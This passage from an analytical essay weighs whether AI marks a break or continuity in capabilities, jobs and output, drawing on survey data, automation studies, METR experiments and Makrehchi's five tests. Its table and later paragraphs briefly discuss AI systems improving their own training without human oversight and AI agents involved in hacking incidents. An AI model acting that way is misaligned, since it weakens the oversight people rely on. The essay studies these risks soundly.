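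The US Census Bureau's business survey has a longer series, but the Bureau created a break in it by changing the question. The survey first asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from about 4 per cent in autumn 2023 to about 10 per cent two years later. Late in 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share rose to about 18 per cent. A bakery that used a chatbot to write job adverts could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Joining the two series therefore makes AI use appear to accelerate sharply at the end of 2025. The Bureau could have measured how much of the acceleration was real by asking a random half of firms each question for a few months.

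### What has happened to jobs and output

In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2020) examined whether the pattern of automation had changed before language models spread. They used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of American job were between 1999 and 2019, and looked for job features that predicted the reported level of automation. The 25 best predictors together explained about 55 per cent of the variation. These features fit traditional kinds of automation, and they predicted automation about equally well throughout the period. The jobs themselves, however, had become more suitable for automation. Increases in automation did not predict changes in pay or employment.

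Scholl and Hanson found no sign of an automation revolution during those twenty years, though many people had announced one. Their data end three years before ChatGPT, so they provide a baseline for judging language models but don't measure their effects. The negative correlation with exposure to robots suggests that the old predictors may fail if firms use AI agents widely. Scholl and Hanson's method could detect that failure even if total employment hardly changed.

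*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Budget Lab at Yale, 2025) compares how fast the mix of occupations changed after ChatGPT appeared with how fast it changed when firms adopted computers and the internet. It measures the change from each starting point as half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of workers, so if 2 per cent of all workers moved from clerical jobs to care work, the measure would rise by 2 percentage points. In the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared, the mix changed only slightly faster than in the earlier periods, and much of the change had begun before ChatGPT. The paper found no discernible disruption of the labour market as a whole.

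Such a broad measure could miss a serious change for a small group. If young people in occupations that use AI heavily made up 3 per cent of workers, and AI pushed a tenth of them into other occupations, the measure would rise by only 0.3 points. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño cite research that found early job losses among young workers in exposed occupations, as well as a study that found only small effects on earnings and hours. Margondai and colleagues conclude that the shift from doing work to checking it is so far barely visible in labour-market data.

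In software there are fewer steps between delegation and a finished product. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) in which code rose eightfold and releases rose 30 per cent. If that relationship held steadily, each doubling of code would come with about 9 per cent more releases. A large break in the amount of code could therefore be hard to see in noisy release data, especially where people still have to review what AI agents write.

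Experiments with developers have a different problem. METR compared how long developers took on tasks with and without AI, but some of the keenest users no longer wanted to do certain tasks without it. METR (2026) concluded that its results probably understated the gain from AI because they left out the people and tasks that benefited most. Lower pay in the second round may also have discouraged some people from taking part. A series of such experiments could hide a real break, because more people drop out as the tools improve.

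### Makrehchi's five tests

Makrehchi proposed five practical tests to distinguish continuity from what he calls a singularity, a change so fast that familiar laws and institutions become obsolete. He set no numerical thresholds, so the verdicts below rest on judgement of the evidence up to November 2026.

| Test | What would indicate a regime shift | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastability | Simple models of AI progress fail abruptly in many domains | Not met |
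| Self-improvement | AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight | Partly met |
| Governance | Harm grows faster than oversight | Cannot be judged |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data no longer limit progress | Cannot be judged |
| Social absorption | Labour markets, education and law are overwhelmed within months | Not met |

The verdict on forecastability is the least certain. A forecaster who extended the 2023 trend would have underestimated progress in programming and mathematics after 2024, and thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. But Epoch's index has since followed a new linear trend, and there is little evidence of a break outside subjects with checkable answers. If METR's estimate for Anthropic holds for the whole industry, this verdict would need to change.

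Only one of the self-improvement test's two conditions holds. AI systems probably contribute materially to their successors, but people still direct the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Makrehchi's wording would make the test hard to fail as long as a person signs off on each step, so how much of the work that person checks matters more than whether someone signs off.

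Governance is hard to judge because nobody has a consistent measure of harm per delegated task. The Indian Express mentions several high-profile hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, but publicised incidents could multiply because agents became more dangerous, people used more of them, or companies began to report them. At the software company where AI came to write most of the code, measures of quality held steady while human review declined.

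METR saw no evidence of a resource bottleneck that would significantly slow Anthropic over the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this because it had changed its mind several times as more data arrived. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Even without such a bottleneck, computing power could still limit how fast the company can go.

The absorption test looks the clearest, but it sets a demanding standard for a regime shift. If homework no longer shows what pupils know, a school has a serious problem even if the full effects on the school system take ten years to appear. Makrehchi thinks most uses of AI follow the normal pattern while extreme ones risk a rupture, and he would rather ask where AI stands on both curves than choose between them.

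### Lag or continuity

There is fairly good evidence of a break in some capabilities, but no comparable break in jobs or output. Supporters of the regime-shift view can explain this as a delay, because something that starts small can grow quickly for a long time before anyone notices. If AI agents did 0.1 per cent of all work without supervision, and that share doubled every six months, it would take 20 months to reach 1 per cent, a level most labour statistics would miss. A year later it would be 4 per cent.

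On the continuity view, the mismatch is to be expected, partly because organisations adapt slowly. Another reason is that the capabilities that sped up most are those with answers a computer can check, and the parts of a job without such answers soon limit the effect of that progress. The 1966 commission on automation also found that technological change had sped up without a sharp break.

Delay by itself can't settle the dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor also predict delay. They expect it to last for decades and give institutions time to adapt, whereas supporters of the regime-shift view expect it to end abruptly, perhaps because AI agents take over reorganising firms. An appeal to delay is also worthless unless it comes with a date, such as a prediction in 2026 that the effects will appear in three years, because without one it can't be proved wrong.

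Software is the best current evidence for the continuity view. Releases rose much less than the amount of code written, and slow adoption can't easily explain that gap. Supporters of the regime-shift view can answer that testing and management still follow routines designed for human programmers. This is plausible, and if it is right, companies that have redesigned those routines should by now be releasing much more software than companies that haven't.

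Comparing companies could separate the two readings sooner than national statistics could. Researchers could group firms by when they reorganised their work around AI, and measure output per worker two, three and four years later. If delay explains the lack of a break so far, the earliest firms should pull ahead first and the others should follow at similar intervals. If the work still done by humans limits the gains, the early firms should improve at first and then level off. Firms that reorganise early may be better run anyway, so researchers would have to compare each firm with its own record before the change.

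The capability series need harder tests in subjects without checkable answers. If improvement in legal advice or project planning scores sped up as much as it has in mathematics, the argument that AI progress bypasses most of a job would be much weaker. METR could also use the same index to repeat its assessment at Anthropic and other developers. If the rate of progress stayed near twice the old one, it would resemble the break of 2024, when progress moved to a faster but steady pace. If it rose to four times the old rate and then eight, that would be evidence that each generation of AI was speeding up the next.

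The most useful figures on delegation would be the share of tasks people hand over completely and the share of that work anyone checks. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño have published their instructions and ratings, so a later study could rate the same tasks with both the old and the new models to tell whether higher ratings came from a better AI agent or a more generous rater. Scholl and Hanson's analysis could also be repeated with job data from after 2022. Language models would be extending the old pattern of automation if the same job features still predicted it, but the pattern would have broken if those features no longer did and jobs full of reading, writing and analysis became the most automated, whether or not total employment had fallen.
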